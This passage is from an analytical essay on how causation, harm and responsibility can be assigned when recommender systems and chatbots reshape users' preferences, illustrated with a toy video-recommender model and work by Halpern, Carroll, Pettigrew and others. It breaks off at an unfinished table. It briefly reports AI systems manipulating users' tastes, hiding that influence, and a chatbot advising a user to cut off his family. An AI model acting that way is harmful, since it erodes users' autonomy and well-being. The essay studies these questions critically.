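Suppose a chatbot's memory labels users as anxious if they say they are anxious when signing up or mention a worry in any message. One user says nothing when signing up but mentions a worry in every message. The cause of the label is "a worry in at least one message". "A worry in every message" is too narrow, because the user would still have got the label if they had left a worry out of one message. "Anxiety at sign-up or a worry in some message" is broader than it needs to be. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) uses an abstract example with the same structure to show why marking individual events isn't enough.

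In the case of the eight videos, the cause is that the recommender showed at least five of them. This single statement replaces 70 overlapping causes, and no one has to choose which videos to blame.

Sometimes there is no most similar alternative. Suppose a user watches every week forever, and we consider alternatives in which they eventually stop. For each one, stopping a week later would have been closer to what happened. Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore change the second condition. For every alternative that doesn't fit the pattern, there must be another that is at least as similar and lacks the effect. They also give an algorithm that finds the cause.

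The algorithm works on systems that move in steps between a finite number of states, so an investigator would still have to choose a time step and round the user's appetite to one of a fixed set of levels. If the same inputs could have led to a different result by chance, the theory identifies no cause. This makes the theory hard to apply to chatbots, which usually generate text partly at random, unless the investigator also treats the random choices as inputs.

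Patterns also don't always have an order in time: if two things both keep happening forever, neither pattern comes before the other. Carelli and colleagues prove that if the effect is that something keeps recurring, the cause is a pattern of the same kind. When the effect is that a system eventually settles into a permanent condition, as many feedback loops do, the cause isn't always the same kind of pattern as the effect. In the worst case, the cause takes enormously more space to write down than the effect, and no algorithm can avoid that.

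### When other parties would have reacted

Temporal causality makes no distinction between an action that someone chose freely and one that responded to someone else. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, build this distinction into their definition. (The processes in the title are models in which several agents act in turn or together, each with limited information.)

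In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes each one unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Changing only the first action wouldn't have saved the victim, because the assassin would have used the second chance. The but-for test therefore gives a strange cause with two parts, poisoning the water and later not poisoning it. Halpern's definition gives the expected answer, the poisoning alone, because the investigator can hold the later inaction fixed.

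But holding later actions fixed can also mislead. In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If we hold the poisoned wine fixed and move the antidote to the wine, the victim lives, so under Halpern's definition the bodyguard's choice was a cause of the death. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic think this is wrong because the assassin would have responded to an antidote in the wine by poisoning the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

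This method starts from a smallest set of actions that would have had to change to avoid the outcome. An action in that set counts as part of the cause only if the agent would still have had the same information when choosing it as it actually had. Otherwise, the action is only a condition under which the other actions were causes. This gives the intended answers in both examples. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, with 12 actions per game, most games had at least two actions that Halpern's definition counted as parts of causes but that failed this information test. For the but-for test, most games had at least three such actions.

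In the recommender model, the new definition oddly counts only the video shown in week 1 as the cause of an appetite above 3 hours. If only weeks 1 and 2 can be changed, both must be changed to keep the appetite from exceeding 3 hours. But in week 2 the recommender was responding to an appetite of 2.8 hours, which would have been 2 if it had shown nothing in week 1. The video shown in week 2 therefore isn't part of any cause, even though removing it lowers the final appetite by more than removing the week 1 video does.

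Fatemi and Gowda (2024), in *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, identify causes without imagining a different past. They calculate the lowest probability of an outcome that any future actions could achieve, and call this the outcome's "grit". Roughly, an event is a cause if it raises the outcome's expected grit and nothing later brings it back down. They estimate grit from recorded data using reinforcement learning, without needing a causal graph.

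By this definition, only the video shown in week 3 caused the appetite to exceed 3 hours, because until then the recommender could still have prevented it by showing nothing. The definition makes sense for an accident in which someone missed the last chance to act, but it seems too generous to the recommender when the change is slow, because nothing the recommender does counts as a cause while it could still prevent the result.

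### How much of an effect passes through later choices

Besides asking whether an action was a cause, we can measure how much of its effect depended on what others did next. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, consider an AI system that suggests treatments to a clinician, who can override them. A different suggestion might have saved the patient only because it would have changed what the clinician did next, not because the suggested treatment was better.

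The method measures the part of an effect that passes through the clinician by comparing three versions of events. In the first, the AI system makes the alternative suggestion. The second is what actually happened. In the third, the AI system does what it actually did, but the clinician acts as they would have after the alternative suggestion. The difference between the second and third versions is the part of the effect that passes through the clinician. The method assumes an acyclic model, so a loop has to be unrolled.

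In the recommender model with *g* = 1, suppose the recommender shows one extra hour today. The table gives the extra appetite this causes, first if the recommender keeps responding to the user, and then if we hold its later recommendations at what they would have been without that hour.

| Weeks later | Recommender keeps responding | Later recommendations fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
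| 3 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| All later weeks together | 4 | 0.8 |

If the recommender keeps responding, nine tenths of the extra appetite carries over each week, and the total is 0.4/(1 − 0.9), or 4 hours. If its later recommendations are fixed, only half carries over, through the user's habit, and the total is 0.4/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8 hours. The other 3.2 hours come through the recommender's later responses. We can also calculate the 3.2 hours directly by leaving out the extra hour but having the recommender act in later weeks as if it had shown that hour.

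*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) proves a general formula for this kind of division. In a simulated sepsis case, treatment failed after the clinician followed the AI system's advice at one step. If the clinician had chosen a different treatment at that step, the patient would have had an 82% chance of recovery. About 46% of the effect of switching treatments came from what the clinician and the AI system would have done afterwards, and 54% from the change in the patient's condition.

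The division is less clear when the parts of an effect depend on each other. Suppose a patient recovers only if they get a new drug today *and* the clinician adjusts the dose tomorrow in response. Adjusting the dose without the drug achieves nothing, so the formula assigns the whole effect to the drug's influence on the patient. If we started instead with the drug alone, which also achieves nothing, we would assign the whole effect to the clinician. In the recommender model the parts add up, so the order doesn't matter.

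The answer depends on who counts as an agent. So far we have treated the user's appetite as part of the recommender's surroundings. If we treat the user as an agent too, all 4 hours depend on the user's reactions, because extra video has no effect on the appetite of someone who doesn't react to it. A company could then truthfully say that the whole effect depended on the user, and the user could correctly reply that four fifths of it also depended on the recommender's later choices.

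### One recommendation or the whole policy

A recommender's *policy* is its rule for choosing what to show, which in the small model is the number *g*. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, only variables can be causes, and so far *g* has been a fixed number in an equation. Making it a variable removes many of the earlier difficulties. Under a policy with *g* = 0.5, the appetite in week 4 would have been 2.88 hours, so the actual policy was a but-for cause of the appetite exceeding 3 hours. The policy with *g* = 0.5 would also have shown four of the eight videos in week 1, and the next week's appetite would have been 2.4 hours. The investigator doesn't have to find a combination of weeks or videos.

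Sometimes it is better to name a single action as the cause. If a chatbot tells someone to stop taking a medicine and they do, that one message may be a but-for cause of what follows. Naming the policy instead would hide what went wrong, since the same policy also produced thousands of harmless messages. For a gradual change like the rise in the user's appetite, the policy is the more informative cause, because the company chose *g* and nobody chose the individual hours.

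An investigator who does want to count single recommendations risks counting the same effect more than once when adding them up. With *g* = 1, the appetite settles at 10 hours, compared with 2 hours if the recommender shows no sensational video, so the policy accounts for 8 hours. The recommender is then showing 10 hours every week. If the investigator attributes 0.8 hours of appetite to each hour shown, the total is 8. If they attribute 4 hours to each, the total is 40, because that figure includes the effects of later recommendations that they also count separately. Four hours is the right figure for the effect of a single extra hour, such as one that an advertiser paid for, but not for each hour's share of the 8.

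Naming the policy as the cause doesn't settle which other policy to compare it with. Halpern's definition requires only that some alternative would have avoided the outcome, and *g* = 0.5 would have. The company might reply that the only realistic alternative was *g* = 0.9, which would have left the user with an appetite of 3.87 hours in week 4, still well above 3.

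## Harm when the system has changed what the user wants

Even if a court accepts that the company's policy caused the user's appetite to rise, the rise may not have harmed the user. At *g* = 1 the appetite settles at 10 hours a week and the recommender shows 10 hours, so the user gets what they want. Anyone who calls this harm has to say what outcome it is worse than, and whose idea of what is good for the user they are using to compare them.

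### Worse off than otherwise

Philosophers most often define harm by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Under the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms someone overall if they would have been better off without it (Hanna 2015, *Harm*). This account applies the but-for test to well-being and has similar problems.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses the two best-known problems with the account. The first is preemption, as in the earlier example of Suzy, Billy and the bottle. In the philosopher Ben Bradley's version, a heart attack kills Batman a millisecond before a flaming cannonball would have, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. A recommender company could likewise argue that a rival with the same *g* would otherwise have raised the user's appetite just as much.

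The other problem, omission, is that the account counts some failures to benefit people as harms. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. By the same reasoning, a video site harms every viewer it could have shown something better.

Bradley concluded that philosophers should replace the concept of harm with better-behaved ones. Most have not done so, and counterfactual accounts are still dominant, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). A recent repair in Thieme's *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* gives priority to the "relevant alternatives" to an act. Somebody still has to decide which alternatives are relevant, and two formal definitions make that decision explicit.

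### Two formal definitions

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a *default action* that the assessor chooses:

harm = average of max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y′*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

Here *a* is the action taken, *ā* is the default action, and *x* is the context, meaning everything relevant that the action can't affect. The actual outcome is *y*, and *y′* is an outcome the default might have produced. *U* is the user's utility, or how good an outcome is for them. The average weights each *y′* by its probability, given what actually happened. The formula counts only the cases where the default would have been better, and a matching formula for benefit counts the rest. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's total advantage over the default.

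The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm of treatment 1 is 0, because anyone who dies would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of patients, and half of those would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. A system that only counts survivors rates the treatments equally, but one that gives harm extra weight will choose treatment 1. Giving harm extra weight can sacrifice little benefit. In a dosing model for the drug aripiprazole, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

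Whether keeping the golf clubs counts as harm depends on the default action. If the owner has no duty to give them away, the default is to keep them and there is no harm. If the owner is a shop clerk and the other person has paid, the default is to hand them over. In cases of preemption, the assessor can ignore some causal paths. For example, when a thief takes clubs that a second thief was about to take, the assessor leaves out the effect of the first theft on the second thief. The assessor therefore supplies a causal model, a utility function, a default action or policy and, if needed, a list of paths.

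Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility*, *d*, in place of a default action. An action harms someone if:

1. The utility of the actual outcome is below *d*.
2. There is an alternative action and a better outcome such that taking the action rather than the alternative caused the actual outcome rather than the better one.

"Caused" has Halpern's meaning, so the assessor can hold other facts fixed, which deals with the cannonball case. Harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not in reality have led to something worse. In one example, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and the crash injures the person in the driver's seat. If we hold fixed that the two cars didn't collide, the driver would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve was harmful. In reality, not swerving would have injured the driver more, so the harm wasn't strict,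 and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. The driver may reply that the car should have sounded an alert. If an alert would have prevented any injury, adding that option to the model makes the harm strict.

The assessor supplies a causal model with a list of alternatives, a utility function and *d*. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing *d* and regard this flexibility as a strength. For example, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters expect one, but not in much of Europe.

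Each definition has awkward cases. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and gives a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm by definition. Richens and colleagues would make no treatment the default here, since the question is whether the drug did harm. That answers the objection, but it also shows how much the measured harm depends on the choice of default. A recommender company would like the default to be whatever its competitors do. If they all match the user's appetite, *g* = 1 is the default and its harm is zero.

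Richens and colleagues give their own counterexample, in which a soldier is drowning in view of two enemy sharpshooters. One will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have in any case. Under the definition with a default utility, the assessor can hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, and the officer then counts as having harmed the soldier. The example of the bodyguard and the poisoned wine raised the same problem for Halpern's definition of a cause. The problem is likely to come up often in feedback loops, because each party reacts to the others.

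### The same recommender as harm and as benefit

Let the user's welfare be minus the squared gap between the hours shown and the hours wanted, so that it is highest, at 0, when the two are equal. The table compares the settled state at *g* = 1 with life without a recommender, in which the user sees no sensational video.

| Judged by | No recommender (0 hours shown) | *g* = 1 (10 hours shown) |
|---|---|---|
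| The old taste (2 hours wanted) | −4 | −64 |
| The new taste (10 hours wanted) | −100 | 0 |

If the default is having no recommender, the formula with a default action gives a harm of 60 by the user's old taste, but no harm and a benefit of 100 by the new taste. The definition with a default utility has the same problem. With a default utility of −4, the recommender harmed the user by the old taste. By the new taste, no default utility could make it harmful, because the user's welfare is already as high as it can go.

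An obvious fix is to let utility depend on the appetite as well as the hours, so that each life is judged by the appetite the person has while living it. Welfare then rises from −4 to 0. But this is a third standard, not a neutral one, because it treats a change of taste as harmless in itself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that adding preferences to the description of the world doesn't settle which preferences should count.

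The loop also moves the baseline for judging harm. This week's recommendation can't affect this week's appetite, so the appetite is part of the context, but earlier recommendations produced it. Suppose an auditor asks each week whether the user would have been better off with no video that week. In week 1 the user wants 2 hours, and 2 hours is worth 4 points more than none. Once the appetite has settled, 10 hours is worth 100 points more than none. The auditor finds a larger benefit every week, but by the user's original taste, the whole change is a loss of 60 points.

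Switching the recommender off makes things worse before it makes them better. A user who wants 10 hours and gets none has a welfare of −100. As the appetite fades, this improves to −36, −16 and −9 over the following weeks and approaches −4. A default utility can shift in a similar way if it depends on what people have come to expect. After a year of 10 hours a week, a user might expect 10 hours as an American waiter expects a tip, and a company that cut back to 4 would then seem to be doing harm.

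An assessor can avoid the moving baseline by comparing whole policies, starting from the point before the first recommendation. The assessor still has to choose between the two rows of the table.

### The old preferences or the new ones

Carroll and colleagues extend the usual model of reinforcement learning so that a person's reward function, which represents how much they value each result, can change in response to what an AI system does. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He currently doesn't want to see them, even if he later comes to believe them. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would always want to see them. They call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best by all the preferences the person could come to have. The recommender is another such case, because 2 hours is best by the user's old taste and 10 hours is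 best by the new one.

Most people will side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look good. If the hours in the small model were hours of piano practice, many people would say the system had given the user a love of music. So no formula that uses only the numbers can be right about both stories.

Judging a system by the user's *initial preferences*, like training it on them, removes the reward for making people easier to please, but it also disregards any later change of mind. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who at first endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that served those preferences would keep encouraging the patterns, even if he would later have questioned them. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) gives the example of Blandine, who wanted for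 years to be a musician but has completely lost the wish. On the same day, she gets offers to join a band and to study physics. It would be strange to tell her to join the band on the grounds that she used to want to be a musician.

An assistant that holds users to their old preferences can also slow changes they need to make. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models assistants that keep a running estimate of their users' values and pull the users towards it, while experience pulls each user towards values that suit current circumstances. If circumstances drift steadily, and we leave out chance and social influence, the equations imply that the assistant multiplies the user's lag behind circumstances by 1 + α/λ, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how fast it updates its estimate. If α is twice λ, the user lags three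 times as far behind as they would without the assistant.

The advantage of *final preferences* is that they belong to someone who knows what the change is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person something they could not have learned otherwise and changes their core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example. Someone who has never been in love can't easily judge whether it would be good for them.

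But if we judge a change by people's final preferences, we must approve of any change that leaves them content. If each hour of video added 27 minutes to the next week's appetite instead of 24, the appetite at *g* = 1 would settle at 20 hours instead of 10, and welfare measured by the new taste would still be 0, the best possible score. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which someone devoted to a spouse, friends, philosophy and mountain biking can take a pill that erases all these attachments and leaves them happier, wanting only to read about science. Few people would take the pill, and hardly anyone would think it acceptable to slip it into someone's drink.

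Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows that the problem can arise without anyone else's interference. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has and be glad that she didn't have a different one. She can predict this gladness now, but it is still a bad reason not to wait.

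The same worry arises when people adapt their preferences to having too little. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Judged by his new preferences, the fox loses nothing if the grapes are kept from him. Elster calls preferences that people adjust to what is possible for them *adaptive preferences*. The recommender's user has adjusted upwards rather than downwards, but in both cases the available options shaped the preference, which then seems to justify those options.

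One might instead judge each life by the preferences that go with it. McKerlie (2007), commenting on work by the philosopher Krister Bykvist, agrees that when a choice will create one of two future selves who would disagree about it, it is prudent to choose the self with more well-being. In the small model, that is the self with the recommender, whose life scores 0, compared with −4 without it. The scores differ only because a user without the recommender gets no video. If that user found their 2 hours elsewhere, both lives would score 0, and the change from 2 hours to 10 would not affect the comparison.

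A person's preferences may not consistently show which life is better for them. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't. The recommender's user is in the opposite position and would prefer whichever life they led, because that life shaped their tastes. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, note that people facing a life-changing choice might likewise be happy either way, so their later judgment can't show which option was better.

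### Preferences about preferences, and life left undisturbed

A user might watch 10 hours a week, enjoy it, and wish they didn't want to. Giang, an example from Pettigrew, values seriousness in everything but would like to value it a little less, as his friend Gail does. Judging a change by the person's *preferences about their own preferences* would explain why Giang's is welcome and the viewer's isn't. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their framework can't directly express such preferences.

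A system can change these preferences too. A recommender that surrounds the user with cheerful people who watch 10 hours a week may remove both the wish and the reason for it. People also take such instructions back. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. The assistant should obey if she has reconsidered and refuse if she is having the lapse she foresaw, but it can't tell which is happening from her two instructions alone.

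*Undisturbed development* means judging harm by what the person would have come to want without the system's influence. The earlier penalty on shifts away from "safe" preferences used a version of this standard. The standard allows for changes that would have happened anyway but, like path-specific training, doesn't count a tutor's teaching as a benefit.

For a recommender, the more serious objection is that nobody develops undisturbed, since friends, advertisers and competing sites all influence what people want. Suppose the user would otherwise have used a rival site with *g* = 0.9. Their appetite would have settled at 7.14 hours, and the rival would have shown them 6.43. Judged by the taste they would have developed there, the harm from this company's recommender is about 7.7, compared with 60 when there is no rival and the harm is judged by their old taste. By this measure, a company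 does less harm when its competitors are worse. An assessor could exclude rival recommenders, but would then be deciding which influences count as part of a normal life.

### Averages and unanimity

Pettigrew's own answer is that people choosing for themselves should use a weighted average of their past, present and future values. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short statement of the view, explains that future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves because they may have made sacrifices for the present one.

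In the small model, let *w* be the weight on the new taste and 1 − *w* the weight on the old. Average welfare is −4 − 96*w* without the recommender and −64 + 64*w* with it. The recommender raises average welfare if *w* is above 0.375, and with equal weights the increase is 20. Whether it counts as a benefit therefore depends on the weight, and the obvious ways of setting the weight favour the company. If each taste is weighted by how long the user has it, a recommender that changes people quickly will score better than a slow one. Pettigrew is writing about people who choose for their own future selves, but a company that chooses for its users can't claim the same freedom to trade one self off against another.

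Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which calls a policy *unambiguously desirable* if it scores at least as well as inaction under every preference the person could come to have. In the small model, the old taste is the hardest to satisfy because it is for the least video. No video and 4 hours of video both score −4 by that taste, so the recommender may show anything up to 4 hours. In the settled state, this permits any *g* up to about 0.77.

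That result is sensible, but it depends on the user having no other source of video. If they would have found their 2 hours elsewhere, inaction scores 0 by the old taste, and the only amount that passes is exactly 2 hours. Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in some of their own examples, where doing nothing was the only unambiguously desirable policy. They compared eight possible aims for an AI system and found that each either rewarded undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be much use. They remain fairly optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

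### A standard the system can't move

The remaining option is to judge by something other than the user's preferences. Martha Nussbaum and other defenders of the capability approach ask what a person is able to do and be, such as whether they can stay healthy, get an education and take part in politics. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, from a book by Ingrid Robeyns, explains that this approach is appealing because people who adapt to bad circumstances can feel better than those circumstances warrant. A recommender can't improve its score on such a standard just by making users easier to please.

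Someone has to choose what goes on the list, however, and applying it may mean overruling a competent adult. This matters little when the damage is severe. Eugene Torres's break with his family, on a chatbot's advice, would be a harm under almost any account of a good life, whatever he wanted at the time. A taste for sensational video is much harder to assess. Watching it ten hours a week might crowd out sleep and friends, or it might replace something equally trivial. Applying an objective standard requires facts about the rest of the user's life, which the recommender's records don't contain.

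### A wrong without a loss of welfare

Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of justice when the process that shaped those wants may have "preempted" the choice. This suggests that a user could have a complaint about how a system changed their wants, even if the change left them no worse off.

Governments face a similar problem when they *nudge* people, steering their choices without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) acknowledges that this test needs more work when the nudge itself produces the later preferences. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) examines this problem. A blog post with the same title and argument imagines a government that nudges someone into adopting a child. The new parent would come to value raising the child and would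 approve of the nudge. The nudge still seems wrong, because nudges are supposed to help people reach their own ends, and this one replaced those ends.

A recommender company's users may not have chosen to want more videos, even though they chose to watch them and the company has less power than a government. Suppose two companies each have a user who goes from watching 2 hours of video to 10. The first company tells new users that this usually happens and offers a setting that prevents it, which its user turns down. The second knows the same facts and hides them. Both users end up with the same hours and the same appetite for videos, so the standards that use only those numbers give both companies the same score. If the second company treated its user worse, that must be because of what it did, not how the user ended up.

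Someone who cares only about welfare can reply that hidden influence usually leaves people worse off, so a rule against it is worth having even if it sometimes forbids something harmless. This is a good reason for the rule, but it doesn't explain why the second user has a complaint of their own. A person who secretly reads a friend's diary has wronged the friend, even if nothing comes of it and the friend never finds out. The user's complaint seems similar, although it supports a weaker claim than harm does and doesn't show how much the user lost.

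It is harder to say what makes a process illegitimate. Parents and schoolfriends shape people's tastes without asking permission, and nobody thinks all of those tastes are suspect. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that deliberately changing one's own character leaves a person with coherent preferences, while the fox's kind of adaptation doesn't. Coherence can't be enough to make a recommender's influence legitimate, because a user who wants 10 hours, gets 10 hours and is happy with both may have coherent preferences.

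Another test is whether the user would still accept the new preference after learning how it came about. This would identify users who felt tricked, but someone who now loves the videos may not mind. Asking people beforehand avoids this problem, though Paul's work suggests that they can't give fully informed consent to an experience that will transform them. That is a bigger obstacle when the experience is becoming a parent than when it is watching a familiar kind of video. The company has records of many earlier users and can tell a new user how many hours per week people usually end up watching. To find out whether it did so, an investigator doesn't first have to decide whether to rely on the user's old tastes or the new ones.

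## Dividing responsibility between user, system and developer

A company accused of changing its users' tastes can reply that the users chose what to watch. Nick Clegg (2021), then Facebook's head of global affairs, gave the best-known version of this defence in the essay *You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango*. Clegg objects to books and films that portray people as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will". According to Platformer's *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*, the essay's main claim is that individual users are, and should be, in control of what they see. To give them more control, Facebook moved two filters to the top of the News Feed, one for posts from friends and pages the user had picked and one for the most recent posts. Clegg also told Platformer that Facebook had no reason to polarise people, because advertisers dislike unpleasant material and the company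 wants people to still be using it in 10 or 20 years.

Critics replied that the feed helps to produce the choices it follows. According to RNZ's *How Facebook's algorithm is changing the world* (2021), the essay's argument is that the algorithm only reflects what users feed it. Andrew Chen, a researcher at the University of Auckland, told RNZ that the algorithm was more like a funhouse mirror, which distorts what people show it. Carmi (2021), in *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's myth of the empowered user*, points out that most styles of tango have a leader and a follower. Carmi's team found that half of the UK adults it surveyed liked personalised services, but more than 90% did not want companies to track their behaviour over time, which is how personalisation works. In focus groups, people saw no point in changing their settings because they expected the company to change them back.

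The small model supports part of each side's case. If the user watched only half of what the recommender showed at *g* = 1, the appetite would settle at 3.33 hours instead of 10, just as it would if the company halved *g*. In that sense the user has as much control over the loop as the company. But the company would have to change one number once, while the user would have to turn down half of the recommended videos every week, without knowing what would happen if they didn't.

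Chen concedes more than the objection requires. At *g* = 1 the mirror doesn't distort, since the recommender shows exactly as much as the user wants, yet the user's appetite still rises from 2 hours to 10.

### Acting on a preference that someone else produced

Philosophers have long argued about whether people are responsible for acts that come from implanted preferences. In an example from Alfred Mele, Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her equally talented colleague Beth values many other things more than work, until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and enjoys it as much. The question is whether she is as responsible as Ann for doing so.

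The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* distinguishes internalist theories, in which responsibility depends only on what the agent is like inside, from externalist ones, in which it also depends on how the agent came to be that way. An internalist has to treat Ann and Beth alike. An externalist can excuse Beth because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to judge her own values. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists the relevant capacities as the ability to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values.

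Internalism supports Clegg's position, because it holds that a user who wants 10 hours of video, and is content to want them, is as responsible for watching as someone who always wanted 10. For an externalist, the user's case falls somewhere between Beth's and an ordinary change of taste. The user changed by watching videos, not by being rewired overnight, and could have stopped to ask whether they liked how they were changing. But people can only assess a change they notice, and this one never exceeds 48 minutes in a week.

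Either answer concerns only the user. Even if Beth is fully responsible for her long hours, the brainwashers are still responsible for what they did to her. Clegg's argument has the same limit, because showing that the user is also responsible would reduce the company's responsibility only if there were a fixed amount to share out.

### Tracing a habit back to its first week

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but most people still blame the driver for getting drunk. *Tracing* means basing responsibility for an act that the agent could not control on an earlier act that they could. *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (2016) explains that many philosophers use tracing to account for wrongdoers who, like the drunk driver, lack the capacities that responsibility normally requires.

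Tracing also seems to support Clegg's position. The recommender had not influenced the user's appetite of 2 hours in week 1. If the user's 10-hour habit goes back to a decision made that week, nobody had influenced that decision.

The difficulty is that the user may not have known at the time what their choices would lead to. In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argues that many cases that seem to suit tracing fail the usual requirement that a responsible agent knew, or could have known, what they were doing. In one of these cases, a teenager called Jeff sets out to become a jerk and succeeds. Decades later, as a manager, he is callous to the employees he lays off, which he could hardly have foreseen as a teenager. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, revise the knowledge requirement or accept that people are responsible less often than we think.

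John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply in *Truth About Tracing* that Vargas's cases don't meet all the conditions needed to pose a problem for tracing. They think requiring that Jeff could have foreseen the particular layoffs is too demanding, and that it is enough if he could have foreseen treating people badly in some way.

By this looser standard, a new user is probably responsible for some increase, since most people know that watching a lot of something can make them want more of it. It is much less clear that someone who expected to go from 2 hours to 3 has foreseen 10. The company is more responsible than the user by either standard, because it chose *g* in advance and could have predicted both the kind and the size of the change from the records of earlier users. Saying that the user wanted 10 hours by the time it showed 10 is no better an excuse than a driver saying he was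 too drunk to brake.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) gave the first widely used measure of how responsible a cause is. The degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

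The measure helps with the eight videos from week 1, which together raised the next week's appetite to 2.8 hours. The user complained that it reached 2.5. Removing one video keeps the appetite below 2.5 hours only if three others have already been removed, so each video has a degree of 1/4. This fits the sense that each video mattered a little. However, the eight degrees add up to 2, so they can't be shares of a whole. If the records cover each minute instead of each video, the degree of each minute is 1/46.

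Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility that a party should have expected, given its beliefs. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, one gun has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A court could also use the beliefs that a party ought to have had. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who would have known that a drug was dangerous for a patient if he had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure.

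Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition of *blameworthiness* leaves out the counting and asks how much the party believed its action raised the chance of the outcome:

blameworthiness = max{0, Pr(outcome if *a*) − Pr(outcome if *a′*)}

Here *a* is what the party did and *a′* is an alternative. The figure is lower if the alternative would have cost the party more. Suppose the company believes that 90% of new users will pass 5 hours with *g* = 1 and 10% with *g* = 0.5. If we ignore costs, its blameworthiness is 0.8. A user who thinks their own chance of passing 5 hours is 15% if they watch freely and 5% if they set a limit has a blameworthiness of 0.1. Both took part in the same loop, and their scores differ only because their beliefs differ. A company could therefore lower its score by not looking at its own data, unless the assessor uses the beliefs the company should have had.

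Beckers finds a gap in this definition. If every member of a firing squad is sure the others will shoot, no single shot changes the chance of death, so nobody is blameworthy under the definition. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees had earlier proposed that agents should minimise the chance of *causing* the outcome, which handles the firing squad but has its own counterexample. An assassin can throw a switch that makes an explosion certain instead of 60% likely. Throwing it lowers the chance that the assassin's choice causes the explosion, from 60% to 40%, but is plainly wrong.

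Beckers therefore ranks the two aims. An agent should first make the outcome as unlikely as possible and then, among equally good actions, pick the one least likely to cause it. The degree of responsibility is the increase in the chance of the outcome, plus a weight α times any increase in the chance of causing it. This answers a company's defense that a rival would have done the same. If 90% of users would pass 5 hours with either company, the company's blameworthiness is 0 under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Under Beckers's, its degree of responsibility is 0.9α, because it could have avoided causing the outcome. The paper leaves the choice of α open, so the definition establishes that the company bears some responsibility but not how much.

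### Dividing ten hours

None of these measures divides a fixed total, so they can't be used to split the 10 hours. Simple subtraction doesn't work either. The table shows where the appetite settles at *g* = 1 when we remove the recommender, the user's own pull (the 1 hour of new appetite that comes each week from other sources) or both.

| What is present | Appetite settles at |
|---|---|
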